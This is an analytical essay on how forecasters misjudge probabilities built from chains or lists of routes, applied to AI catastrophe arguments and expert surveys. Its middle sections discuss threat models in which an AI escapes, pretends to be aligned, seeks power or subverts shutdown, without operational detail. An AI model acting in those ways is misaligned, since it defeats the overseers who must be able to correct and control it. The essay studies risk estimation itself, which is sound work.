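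This case is the subject's closest example of exactly opposite errors, because omitting the same fact makes one estimate too low and the other too high. The directions of those errors assume positive dependence, however. If the deliveries competed for a single van, so that one arriving on time made the others more likely to be late, assuming independence would overstate the chance that all six are on time and understate the chance that at least one is late.

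The mechanism also does not apply to exclusive routes, since only one of them can happen. Six exclusive routes at 2% each total exactly 12%. Treating them as independent would give 1 − 0.98⁶, or 11.4%, which is slightly too low.

When routes can happen together, adding their chances overstates the total even more than assuming independence does. The six chances of a late delivery add up to 120%, compared with 74% under independence and 48% in fact. Kaufman gives a smaller example of the same problem. Someone who puts the chance of war at 50% with Russia and 50% with China cannot also put the chance of any war at 50%, unless the two wars would only come together. If they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 75%.

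### Omissions and warning signs

Overlooked routes make both kinds of estimate too low. A list omits the probability of any route that nobody thought of, and a chain omits the probability of reaching the outcome without a stage that was wrongly assumed to be necessary.

Suppose a candidate has a 60% chance of winning enough delegates before the convention, and otherwise a 30% chance of winning a contested convention. The candidate's chance of the nomination is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 72%. A forecaster who treated these two routes as required stages would multiply 60% by 30% and get 18%.

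In a list, this omission counteracts the inflation of the listed routes. If an event has a true probability of 60% and the list includes only two mutually exclusive routes of 10% each, a d of 10% raises them to 18% each, and their total of 36% is still far too low. In a chain of likely stages, the omission and the pull toward the middle both lower the answer.

People easily mistake a list of what they can think of for a complete one. *The Most Common Bad Argument In These Parts* calls this "Exhaustive Free Association", where someone rules out every possibility that comes to mind and concludes that nothing else is left. The mechanics who judged why a car wouldn't start assigned too little probability to "all other problems", even though they were shown that category.

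A chain can also omit a necessary stage, which makes the estimate too high, because omitting a stage has the same effect as giving it a probability of 100%. Kaufman's categories for other failures guarded against this, but at the risk of including several moderate probabilities for obstacles that may not exist.

Adding the probabilities of exclusive routes can expose an error that multiplying stages does not, because the total can exceed 100%. In the table above, the list of 12 routes reaches 130%, which is impossible, while the chain of 24 stages reaches 5%, which is possible even though the true probability is 53%. But a total can be far too high before it passes 100%. Six routes total 70%, which is already almost six times the true probability.

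Noticing that the total is impossible and scaling it down to 100% does not remove the error either. Suppose the forecaster with six routes of 2% also judges the chance that none of them happens. The true figure is 88%, and with a d of 10% the forecaster judges it to be about 80%. The seven judgments add up to 150%. Scaling them down to 100% reduces the combined figure for the six routes from 70% to 46%, which is still nearly four times the true 12%.

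Chains need a different check, which is to ask what the figures imply for someone who is already halfway through. In August 2015, Silver could have asked whether Trump would still be a three-to-one outsider after surviving the early contests and the narrowing of the field. A forecaster can also calculate the highest probability that their habits allow for the whole chain. Someone who never goes above 95% for a single stage cannot give a chain of 20 stages more than 36%. For the whole chain to have a 90% chance, the stages would have to average about 99.5% each, which many careful people would be reluctant to write down.

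That reluctance is reasonable for separate questions about which the forecaster knows little, but less so for the late stages of a chain, where earlier successes would have supplied most of the evidence. Arbital suggests that people who have read about overconfidence are especially vulnerable to this mistake. They have learned that events given a 90% chance often happen less than 90% of the time, so they hesitate to assign probabilities that high even when a stage warrants them.

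### Renaming success as failure

Any chain of stages that must all succeed can also be described as a list of failures, any one of which prevents the outcome. Suppose there are six independent stages, each with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of failure. With a d of 10%, a forecaster judges each success at 82% and each failure at 18%. Multiplying the successes gives a 30% chance that the outcome happens. Combining the failures as 1 − (1 − 0.18)⁶ gives a 70% chance that it doesn't. These are the same forecast, so the chain's underestimate and the list's overestimate are the same error.

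The form of an argument is therefore a poor guide to the direction of its bias. When the individual failures are unlikely, the pull toward the middle exaggerates the chance of the outcome that any one of them could cause, whether the forecaster calls the estimate a chain or a list. Overlooking shared causes has the same effect. Saying that a project needs ten things to go right is the same claim as saying that it could fail in ten ways, if each way of failing is one of those things going wrong.

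The choice of arithmetic matters even when the routes are exclusive. Adding six judged probabilities of 11.6% gives 70%. The forecaster could instead judge the chance of avoiding each route, given that none of the earlier ones has happened, and multiply the six answers. With the same d, the chance of avoiding all six is 47%, which leaves 53% for the event. That is closer to the true 12% but still much too high, and because multiplication can never produce a total above 100%, the forecaster loses that warning of an error.

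Juslin, Lindskog and Mayerhofer (2015), in *Is there something special with probabilities?*, tested one problem in both forms. In their first experiment, 20 of 40 Uppsala University students judged a whisky production line with four independent steps. The others judged a mathematically identical problem about viruses and a substance in the blood. Half of each group saw the chance of an error (or its equivalent in the virus problem) at each step and judged the chance of at least one error. The other half saw the chance of no error at each step and judged the chance of none overall. Because the students had exact figures and knew that the steps were independent, any bias had to come from how they combined the numbers.

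Before training, most students overestimated the chance of no error and underestimated the chance of at least one, as they would if they were averaging the steps' chances. If the four steps of a line have error chances of 30%, 20%, 10% and 5%, the chance of at least one error is 52%, but averaging gives 16%. The chance of no error is 48%, but averaging the steps' chances of success gives 84%.

Students who combined the probabilities by intuition made the reverse of both fallacies, judging the chain too likely and the list too unlikely. They were too optimistic about the whisky production line in both forms, so renaming the outcome did not change the direction of their error. A forecaster who calculates the combined probability avoids this mistake but keeps any errors in the probabilities of the separate steps.

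After 60 practice judgments with feedback, the students' typical error fell from 23 percentage points to 9. Students who saw the chances of an error had mostly learned to add them and report somewhat less than the sum. The only students who appeared to multiply were some of those who saw the production line's chances of success. Adding is a good approximation when the chances are small. For steps with error chances of 5%, 2%, 0% and 1%, the sum is 8% and the exact answer is 7.8%. But Juslin and colleagues point out that four error chances above 25% add up to more than 100%, although a production line with four such steps will still sometimes turn out a good bottle.

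## Arguments that AI catastrophe can come by many routes

Writers who expect AI to cause a catastrophe often argue by listing routes to one, whereas Joseph Carlsmith's well-known estimate uses a chain of six premises. A list gives a reliable total probability only if each route has a probability, no catastrophe is counted twice and no important route is missing. Few published arguments meet these conditions, and the two best-known arguments that use the word "disjunctive" do not calculate a total.

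### Scenarios without probabilities

Kaj Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018) responds to the habit of discussing AI catastrophe as a single story. In that story, a research group builds an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities as broad as a person's, which becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala argues that focusing on one story makes people overlook others. It also lets critics object, correctly, that the story depends on many specific details.

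Sotala sorts scenarios by how large an advantage the AI has, how capable it must be before it turns against people, where its capability comes from, how it becomes free to act, and whether there is one AI or several. Each scenario combines one option for each feature. In "the classic takeover", a single AI improves itself rapidly and escapes. In "the gradual takeover", companies and governments hand one function after another to AIs because doing so benefits them, until they depend on the AIs.

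Leaving aside the capability threshold, Sotala's main headings allow 2 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 48 combinations. Sotala doesn't assign them probabilities, and the number of combinations doesn't indicate the total probability of catastrophe. A reader who gave each combination at least 1% would reach a total of at least 48%, whatever the evidence. Adding another two-option feature would double the number of combinations without making catastrophe more likely.

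The finer options also overlap, since one AI could use both cyberwarfare and social manipulation, and the list of dangerous capabilities ends in "something else". The scenarios do not all have the same outcome. A "decisive" advantage would let an AI dominate the world, while a "major" one could cause a catastrophe with ten million or more deaths. Adding up the whole table would therefore not give a probability of extinction.

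Some lists support just one premise of a longer argument. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists several advantages, such as speed and mathematical ability, any of which could let an AGI quickly outperform humans. Even if the list raised that premise's probability from 80% to 99%, the conclusion's probability would be only about a quarter higher than before.

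### Many requirements for survival

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Nate Soares (writing as So8res, 2022) puts the chance of ruin from AGI "in our lifetimes" above 90%. Soares lists what must go right to avoid ruin. The state of the world must allow someone to use AI to good effect, researchers must solve alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend), and the organisation that builds AGI must be able to recognise and use the solution. Soares gives about 15 narrower requirements under these headings, in lists described as "non-exhaustive". For example, researchers must notice every lethal problem in time to solve it, and the team must not leak its technology.

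Survival therefore requires getting through every stage on the list. Soares gives no probability for any stage, so the 90% figure is an overall judgment, not a calculation. A 10% chance of survival would require a conditional probability of about 46% at each of three stages, or about 86% at each of 15. With enough stages, a reader could think each requirement likely to be met and still reach Soares's conclusion.

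Soares expects to be accused of committing the "dual" of the multiple-stage fallacy, and grants that the requirements are correlated because they all depend on humanity's general competence. Survival is at least as likely as humanity being competent enough to meet every requirement, however long the list is.

Suppose survival requires meeting all of 15 requirements, and there is a 10% chance that humanity is competent. If it is competent, it has a 95% chance of meeting each requirement, and otherwise a 50% chance. The overall chance of meeting any single requirement is then 54.5%, and treating the 15 as independent puts the chance of survival at 0.01%. But the requirements all depend on competence, so the correct figure is 4.6%, about 400 times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% chance that humanity is competent. In an argument like this, the judgment about competence matters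 far more than the number of requirements.

Some of the requirements may also be optional. Soares concedes that a good enough technical solution could make up for a badly run team. A commenter called titotal objected that the post assumes, without saying so, that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. If such an AI could fail, people could survive without meeting the requirements. However, Soares also leaves out misuse, which would add to the risk.

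### One project or many

One reply to Soares is that several of the requirements are very likely to be met if the others are, and that one has more or less been met already, since AGI developers employ people to work on alignment. Adding such requirements to the list barely reduces the chance of survival.

The reply treats the risk from any single AGI project as a chain. The AI must have goals that give it a reason to seize power if misaligned (35%), its developers must fail to align it (25%), it must gain access to resources in the real world (75%), and it must be powerful enough to cause doom (80%). Each figure assumes the steps before it:

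0.35 × 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 5.25%

With much more pessimistic figures of 65%, 85%, 85% and 95%, the result is still below one half, at 45%.

Each project is a separate route, because a catastrophe in any one of them would be enough. The reply puts the overall risk at about 25%. If every project carried an independent risk of 5.25%, five or six projects would reach that figure, and 20 would bring the total to 66%. The reply predicts a very large number of AGIs, but also that their outcomes will be highly correlated and that the risk will fall as people get better at alignment and monitoring. It does not calculate how much these considerations offset each other, so most of the final 25% rests on judgment.

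### Whether a long list proves too much

In a fictional dialogue on the forum LessWrong, the pessimist, Doomimir, imagines that two dozen things change between the time when developers can still correct an AI and the time when it is too powerful to correct, and concludes that some of their solutions are bound to fail on the first attempt that matters. Simplicia, the optimist, asks whether this is the multiple-stage fallacy. If 24 independent solutions each have a 95% chance of working, the chance that they all work is only 29%.

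Simplicia adds that a similar list would have seemed to show that nobody could build a program that makes attractive pictures, since the program has to learn what hands look like, what birds look like, which colours go together, and so on. Yet image generators exist, because the problems were not independent. Training that works for birds tends to work for hands too.

The comparison is a good objection to counting each problem as a separate risk, but a weaker reason for optimism about AI. A developer whose program draws bad hands can retrain it, whereas Doomimir is talking about failures that nobody survives to correct. Success with pictures also doesn't show that alignment problems share a solution.

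One response to the dialogue suggests looking at how developers have dealt with problems so far. If a team discovered problems A, B and C only after they occurred, it probably won't prevent problem D. A team that has prevented every low-stakes problem before it arose deserves somewhat more confidence. Unlike a longer list of possible problems, this track record is direct evidence about the conditional probabilities.

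### Survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, list four ways humanity could survive. Scientific barriers could keep AI from becoming extremely powerful (a technical plateau), or humanity could ban AI research (a cultural plateau). If extremely powerful AI does arrive, its goals could keep it from destroying humanity (alignment), or people could reliably detect and disable dangerous systems (oversight).

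Soares thinks survival requires many successes, while Cappelen and colleagues think one is enough and that destruction requires four failures. The discussants of an earlier estimate, *A model-based approach to AI existential risk*, wanted to balance these pessimistic "conjunctive" and optimistic "disjunctive" views of survival.

Cappelen and colleagues estimate the risk by multiplying the chance that a technical plateau fails by the chance that a cultural plateau fails given that the technical one did, and so on through alignment and oversight. Because each chance is conditional on the earlier failures, a future with both a scientific barrier and a ban counts as survival only once. If each of the four has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

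The result is very sensitive to the inputs. A pessimist who gives each survival story a 10% chance gets a 66% chance of destruction, while an optimist who gives each 90% gets 0.01%. Their estimates of destruction differ by a factor of 6,561, but their estimates of survival, 34% and 99.99%, differ only about threefold. Cappelen and colleagues nevertheless think the risk of destruction is at least 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance must give alignment and oversight a combined chance of at least 75% to keep the risk at or below 5%.

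The pull toward the middle could raise or lower this estimate. If d is 10% in the noise formula, an optimist whose evidence supports a 10% chance of failure for each story would say 18%, which raises the estimate from 0.01% to 0.1%. A pessimist whose evidence supports 90% would say 82%, which lowers it from 66% to 45%.

### A missing story

The calculation assumes that the four stories cover every way to survive. In a commentary in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, Leonard Dung objects that an incomplete list makes the risk look too high. Dung's example is a world with many superhuman AIs that would stop one another from destroying humanity. People might have no control over these AIs, so "oversight" poorly describes why humanity survives.

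Suppose each of the four original stories has a 50% chance of failing, and this fifth story would save humanity in 40% of the cases where the other four fail. The risk is then

6.25% × (1 − 0.4) = 3.75%

Leaving out the fifth story made the calculated risk two thirds too high. In general, the correct risk is the calculated risk multiplied by 1 − m, where m is the chance that at least one of the missing stories succeeds if all the listed ones fail.

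Cappelen and colleagues mention that one could add a line for "other survival stories". Dung replies that this makes the list complete only in a logical sense, because nobody can estimate the probability of scenarios they have not thought of. The allowance for such omissions can matter more than everything on the list. In an estimate by the same author as *My P(doom) is 17.42%*, 11 claims gave a risk of 37.5%, which the author then cut to 3.38% to allow for biases and for factors the model had missed. Missing survival stories alone would produce the same cut only if m, the chance that one of them holds when the listed ones fail, were 91%.

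In their response, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that their method gives an upper bound in principle, and they are happy to add Dung's story as a fifth. They doubt that the overestimate is large. They compare their method to predicting whether a friend will come to a party by listing the usual reasons for staying away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. They think it would be strange if the friend stayed away for a reason not on the list.

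But a host can draw on the experience of many guests missing parties, while nobody has seen a civilisation survive extremely powerful AI. Even the mechanics who saw the pruned fault tree assigned too little probability to its catch-all category. So confidence that a list is nearly complete is weak evidence that it is.

Dung proposes combining the two approaches. A list of survival stories gives an upper bound on the risk, and a list of destruction stories gives a lower bound, because it leaves out destruction stories that nobody thought of. If the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, at least one estimate must be wrong.

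These bounds hold only if the probabilities assigned to the listed stories are correct. If the forecaster overestimates each unlikely route to destruction, the supposed lower bound can be far above the true risk. The pessimist's 45% would not be an upper bound if the evidence for 66% were right and the list were complete.

A survival story can also contain an overlooked route to destruction. Kate Vredenburgh argues that a technical plateau would not make humanity safe if weaker AI systems could gradually make society fragile. Cappelen and colleagues answer that, by their definition, AI capable of causing extinction over hundreds of years has not reached a technical plateau. This definition keeps the categories consistent but makes a plateau harder to reach. Anyone who pictured only a sudden takeover when estimating the probability of a plateau will have underestimated the risk.

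### When routes share causes

Vredenburgh draws here on a distinction that Kasirzadeh makes in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). Under the "decisive" hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Under the "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh regards the two hypotheses as complementary.

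These routes are hard to separate when adding their probabilities. Kasirzadeh includes malicious use among the social risks that accumulate. If an attack using AI brings down a society weakened by years of AI-generated misinformation, one analyst could classify the catastrophe as misuse and another as accumulation. Adding the probabilities of the two routes without checking for overlap would count it twice.

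Published lists divide AI risks differently. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) has separate entries for sudden and gradual loss of control. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, and discusses races between developers in another section, which is sensible because a race could make all of these risks worse.

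Suppose there is a 30% chance of a reckless race. If it happens, misuse, loss of control and gradual disempowerment each have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of one another. Without a race, each has a 2% chance. The overall chance of each route is then 16.4%, and adding the three gives 49%. Assuming independence gives 42%. The true chance of at least one is

0.3 × (1 − 0.5³) + 0.7 × (1 − 0.98³) = 30%

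The error is much smaller if the routes are less likely. If a race raised each chance to only 20%, the sum would be 22% and the true figure 19%. Overlap is therefore a serious problem mainly when one cause makes several routes likely.

Some experts seem to think the routes to AI catastrophe overlap heavily. Forecasters quoted in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* argued that AI is becoming so entangled with every path to catastrophe that a catastrophe without AI is hard to imagine. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. These probabilities sum to at least 180%, so the routes can't be mutually exclusive.

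Reducing one danger can also increase another. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that restricting access to powerful models may help against some dangers while making a concentration of power more likely. With such tradeoffs, catastrophes overlap less often, so the sum of their separate probabilities is closer to the probability that at least one occurs.

Neither adding nor multiplying probabilities suits the accumulative hypothesis very well, because no single disruption is sufficient and perhaps none is necessary. If six independent disruptions each have a 30% chance of occurring, and a society collapses when at least three occur, the chance of collapse is about 26%. Adding the six chances gives 180%, and multiplying them gives 0.07%. An analyst needs a model of how the disruptions combine to estimate the chance of collapse from their separate probabilities.

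In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish between extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, and note that a future could include more than one. They describe several interacting pathways but decline to estimate a probability of extinction. They argue that evidence for one step does not support the whole pathway, and that anyone making claims about overall risk must also examine alternative routes and shared vulnerabilities.

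### Fault trees for AI

Fault trees can represent both chains and lists. An AND gate means every event below it must happen, and an OR gate means any one is enough. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes using a fault tree to trace an accident back to its causes, and an event tree to follow an initial event forward to its possible outcomes. A bow-tie diagram joins the two around a critical event. In an example from *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), that event is the loss of effective human control over a powerful AI agent.

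According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), most work on catastrophic AI risk conveys uncertainty through narratives or multiple scenarios rather than explicit probabilities. One exception is a bow-tie model from June 2026, which puts the chance of losing control of advanced AI by 2070 at 12.8%. It lists six threats and the barriers that could stop each one. The last column of the table below is the product of the model's central figures in each row.

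| Threat | Chance it arises | Chance each barrier fails | Chance it causes loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway self-improvement | 15% | 60%, 40%, 45% | 1.6% |
| Power-seeking | 18% | 50%, 55%, 40% | 2.0% |
| An AI that only pretends to be aligned | 20% | 60%, 50%, 45% | 2.7% |
| Permanent lock-in of wrong goals | 12% | 55%, 50%, 45% | 1.5% |
| Subverted shutdown | 14% | 65%, 60%, 40% | 2.2% |
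| Malicious misuse | 10% | 45%, 55% | 2.5% |

The six routes add up to about 12.4%, close to the model's median. Misuse is the least likely threat to arise but makes the second-largest contribution, because it has two barriers while the others have three. A third barrier that failed half the time would halve its contribution. The number of barriers an analyst thinks of can therefore affect the estimate as much as the danger does.

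The model assumes that the threats are mutually exclusive and the barriers independent. But an AI that deceives its developers might also seek power and resist shutdown. If the smaller routes occurred only together with the largest, the total would be 2.7% instead of 12.4%. Dependence between barriers would raise the total. If each route's most reliable barrier failed only when its other barriers also failed, the six routes would add up to about 38%. The model's 90% interval, from 11.3% to 14.4%, reflects uncertainty about the inputs but not about these assumptions.

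*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) suggests modeling connected pathways with Bayesian networks, which represent how events depend on one another. It also recommends reasoning both forward from an AI's capabilities and backward from possible harms, because each search can turn up pathways the other misses.

Another solution is to make the branches exclusive by definition. Herrington, in *We made a map of the doom debate*, presents an online tree built by participants in AI Safety Camp 2026, a research programme. At each fork, users say how likely each kind of world is and how likely a catastrophe would be in it:

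P(E) = P(A) × P(E given A) + P(not A) × P(E given not A)

Here E is the catastrophe and A is, for example, a world in which AI makes it more likely. The probability of E is a weighted average of the conditional probabilities, so adding branches can't push it above the highest of them. The branches must not overlap, so a second post, *We made a map of the Doom Debate*, classifies a world with several dangerous AIs by whether one of them matters more than all the others combined.

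Partition dependence can still affect the result. The tree's reset button sets every value to 50%, which gives half the weight to worlds in which AI doesn't increase the danger. Worlds with a single dominant AI that expects to cause a catastrophe lie four forks down, so they get 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. A user who adjusts too little from these values will underweight the best-known takeover scenario just because of its place in the tree.

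### What a list can correct

The argument for listing routes is that people overlook them. Herrington and the other participants had not thought much about powerful, otherwise aligned AIs making mistakes until they tried to divide up the possibilities, and they now consider such scenarios significantly more likely. Sotala makes a similar point about critics of the classic takeover story, arguing that showing one detailed story to be improbable does little to show that AI is safe.

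Whether a longer list of routes should raise someone's estimate depends on what the estimate already included. Suppose a reader gives AI catastrophe a 3% chance while thinking only of a sudden takeover, then learns of a separate route with a 2% chance. If the routes are mutually exclusive, the reader should move to 5%. A reader whose 3% already covered every route has no reason to move, unless the reader learns from the list that the estimate gave some route too little weight. Forecasters can tell the two cases apart by writing down which routes their estimate covers before they read anyone else's list.

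## Parts and wholes in surveys of AI risk

Researchers have collected many estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe, some for catastrophe overall and some for particular causes. They mostly wanted the estimates themselves and were not testing support theory, so no comparison between the whole and its parts is conclusive.

### A part that got more than the whole

The nearest thing to a test comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. In 2023 it randomly assigned each respondent one of three questions about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One version gave the cause as "future AI advances" and another as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third added a 100-year limit to the first. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the answers, along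 with those from the year before, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

| Cause in the question | Year | Respondents | Mean | Standard deviation | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances | 2022 | 149 | 15.7% | 22.1 | 5% |
| Inability to control AI | 2022 | 162 | 20.5% | 26.2 | 10% |
| AI advances | 2023 | 1,321 | 16.2% | 23 | 5% |
| Inability to control AI | 2023 | 661 | 19.4% | 26 | 10% |
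| AI advances, within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 14.4% | 22.2 | 5% |

Losing control is one of the ways in which AI advances could end in extinction, so it cannot be the more likely of the two. Yet its mean in 2023 was 3.2 points higher. The standard error of that difference is

√(23²/1,321 + 26²/661) = 1.2 points

The gap is therefore about 2.7 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. In 2022 the gap was 4.8 points with a standard error of 2.7, which on its own could be due to chance. Weighting the two years by their precision gives a gap of about 3.5 points with a standard error of 1.1. The 100-year limit, by contrast, lowered the mean by 1.8 points (standard error 1.1), which is the logically correct direction.

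Judging a single part more likely than the whole violates monotonicity, which is a stronger violation than subadditivity. Support theory allows this because it doesn't require a packed description to have at least as much support as each of its components, but it doesn't predict it. If "AI advances" has a support of 16 and the alternative 84, then "inability to control AI" needs a support of about 20 against the same 84, and the theory doesn't explain why the narrower cause should have more. A more likely explanation is the one behind conjunction errors in general, which is that "inability to control" suggests how the disaster would happen, while "advances" does not.

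Misreading could also explain the higher figure for the question about control. Some respondents may have estimated how likely extinction would be *if* people could not control advanced AI. Suppose that respondents, on average, put the chance of losing control and going extinct as a result at 13%, and the chance of extinction once control is lost at 45%. If a fifth of them answered the conditional question by mistake, the mean would be 0.8 × 13% + 0.2 × 45%, or 19.4%. AI Impacts tested its questions by having people think aloud while they answered, which should have caught a common misreading but may have missed an occasional one.

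The medians exaggerate the difference. People favour round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few answers change. Depending on the wording, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least 10%. Only the question about control had a median of 10%, so the 51.4% must come from that question. If two in every hundred people who answered it had said 5% instead of 10% or more, its median would have fallen below 10%.

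Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argues in *FAQ* that since all three versions of the question had medians of at least 5%, researchers as a group put the overall risk at 5% or more. This relies on monotonicity, the rule that a whole is at least as probable as any of its parts. The survey answers call her argument into question. By the same reasoning, the median of 10% for losing control implies at least 10% for AI advances in general, but the people who judged AI advances gave a median of 5%.

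Grace repeated the survey in 2024. In October 2025, Grace still described the results as "coming soon".

### One outcome among five

Nearly all the respondents in 2023 also divided a total of 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". For this question, they assumed that AI would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. On average, they gave the worst outcome 9%.

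The estimate for an "extremely bad" outcome is lower than the 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment from AI advances. It should normally be higher, because "extremely bad" covers more than extinction and the estimate is conditional on very capable AI existing.

Partition dependence could explain the reversal. The question about extinction has two answers, yes and no, with equal shares of 50%, while the other question has five, with equal shares of 20%. If the 7.2-point gap comes entirely from the pull toward equal shares, the weight λ must be 7.2/30, or 0.24, and the risk judged from the evidence alone would be about 5.5%.

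However, the figures do not fit that account well. With λ at 0.24, nobody could give less than 12% to a yes-or-no question, yet at least half of the respondents gave 5% or less. The gap was also much smaller in 2022, when the worst of the five outcomes averaged 14% and extinction from AI advances averaged 15.7%. A bias that depends only on the number of categories should not be four times as large in one year as in another. In 2023, the median was 5% for both questions.

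A list may have had a much larger effect on answers to a question about AI progress. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others when they would be able to do every *occupation*. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the dates should be close. But the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

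Before judging all occupations, the second group had given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Full automation requires automating each of these, so the earlier questions drew attention to where it could fail. Grace and colleagues mention this as one possible cause of the 69-year gap. But only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and some people may have thought of physical work or adoption when they read "occupation". With so many differences between the questions, the comparison can't isolate the effect of listing occupations first.

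### Dividing a catastrophe among scenarios

Specialists in AI safety and governance have also judged the probabilities of the parts without judging the whole. In 2021, 135 of them received a survey and 75 responded. The respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divided the probability among five scenarios and "other scenarios". Three of the five involved powerful, misaligned AI systems taking control of the future. The median was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five and 20% for "other scenarios".

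The catch-all got the largest share, unlike "all other problems" on the fault tree for a car that won't start. Its mean of 25% was well above the 16.7% that an equal split among six categories would give. The specialists evidently doubted that the list was complete, and some described further scenarios in their comments, most of which nobody had written about publicly.

The 25% that the specialists gave to unlisted scenarios may still have been too low. On the pruned fault tree, the mechanics gave the catch-all about half the probability it should have had. If the specialists underestimated by the same proportion, the unlisted scenarios should have had about 50%. To find out, someone would have to turn the scenarios from the comments into named categories and ask a second group to judge the longer list.

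The mean probabilities for the five named scenarios were all close to equal shares, from 15% to 18%, mainly because the specialists disagreed about which scenarios were likely. Few of them spread their probability evenly, and every scenario got 70% or more from at least one specialist. Partition dependence could also have pulled the means toward equal shares, but about 77% of the specialists gave at least one scenario 5% or less, which is possible only if λ, the weight on one sixth, is no more than 0.3 for them.

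These answers cannot show whether a list inflates the total, since everyone was asked to assume a catastrophe. The scenarios could also overlap, and the definition of an AI catastrophe included other kinds of disaster that better decisions about AI would have prevented.

### Totals in a forecasting tournament

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 judged the total risk separately from its parts. According to Williams, they were 89 superforecasters, most of whom had earned the name with accurate short-range forecasts, and 80 experts. They counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, and as extinction if fewer than 5,000 people survived.

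The organisers knew about support theory. A few months earlier, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had proposed practice exercises to help forecasters avoid "sub-additivity traps", such as judging war in the next three years less likely than war in the separate years combined. They thought such checks especially useful for existential risks, because forecasters get little feedback on their accuracy.

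Hadshar gives the superforecasters' medians for each cause by 2100, and for all causes together.

| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Sum of the five | 7.98% | 0.47% |
| Any cause, judged separately | 9.05% | 1% |

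Both sums are below the judged total, the opposite of the usual result. They should fall somewhat short, because the list has no catch-all category for causes it leaves out. About one percentage point for such causes of catastrophe seems reasonable. But for extinction, unlisted causes would need a probability of 0.53% to make up the difference, which is higher than the figure for AI and far higher than any other in the table.

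The more likely explanation is the use of medians, since the medians for the parts can also sum to less than the median for the whole. If three forecasters judge three causes, and each gives a different cause 6% and the other two 1% each, then every forecaster's total is 8%, but the medians for the causes sum to 3%.

The question about five outcomes shows how large this effect can be in real data. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) required each respondent's answers to total 100%. The reported means also total 100%, but the medians (10%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%) add up to 75%. The effect also appears among the specialists who divided a catastrophe among scenarios. Their medians for the three takeover scenarios sum to at most 37.5%, but the median of their individual totals for those three was 50%.

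If the same forecasters were always the most worried, whatever the cause, their median estimates for each cause would add up exactly to the median of their totals. This was partly true of the tournament's participants, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that people who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons. However, their views were spread far more widely on some causes than on others. Superforecasters' median for extinction from AI was about five times their median for nuclear weapons, but *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* calculates that the 5th percentile, excluding answers of zero, was seven times higher for nuclear weapons than for AI.

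The estimates for pathogens have a further weakness, because the total and some of its parts were collected at different times. The organisers worried that discussing these questions might spread dangerous ideas, so they left them out of the main tournament and asked them in separate surveys before and after it.

The experts' figures seem at first to show ordinary subadditivity. Their median total for catastrophe was 20%. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* reports that AI experts gave AI 12% and nuclear experts gave nuclear weapons 8%. These two figures add up to 20%, leaving nothing for pandemics.

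However, no single group produced both of those figures, and people who study a danger may rate it higher than other experts do. For extinction, the same method gives the reverse result. AI experts put the risk from AI at 3%, nuclear experts put the risk from nuclear weapons at 0.55%, and biorisk experts, of whom there were only seven, put the risk from pathogens at 1.01%. These add up to about 4.6%, less than the 6% estimate for extinction from any cause.

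Estimates of biorisk also suggest that people may judge a whole without consulting its parts. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that the biorisk experts' median estimate for extinction from engineered pathogens was 1%, a hundred times the superforecasters' figure. Yet the two groups gave fairly similar estimates for particular pathways, such as laboratory leaks and biological weapons. Williams suggests that one or both groups failed to connect their overall estimate with their estimates for the pathways. The experts may instead have had other pathways in mind, such as an AI releasing a pathogen. The questions about pathways also concerned much smaller disasters than extinction, so the groups could agree on how often a pathogen escapes but disagree about how much harm it could do at worst.

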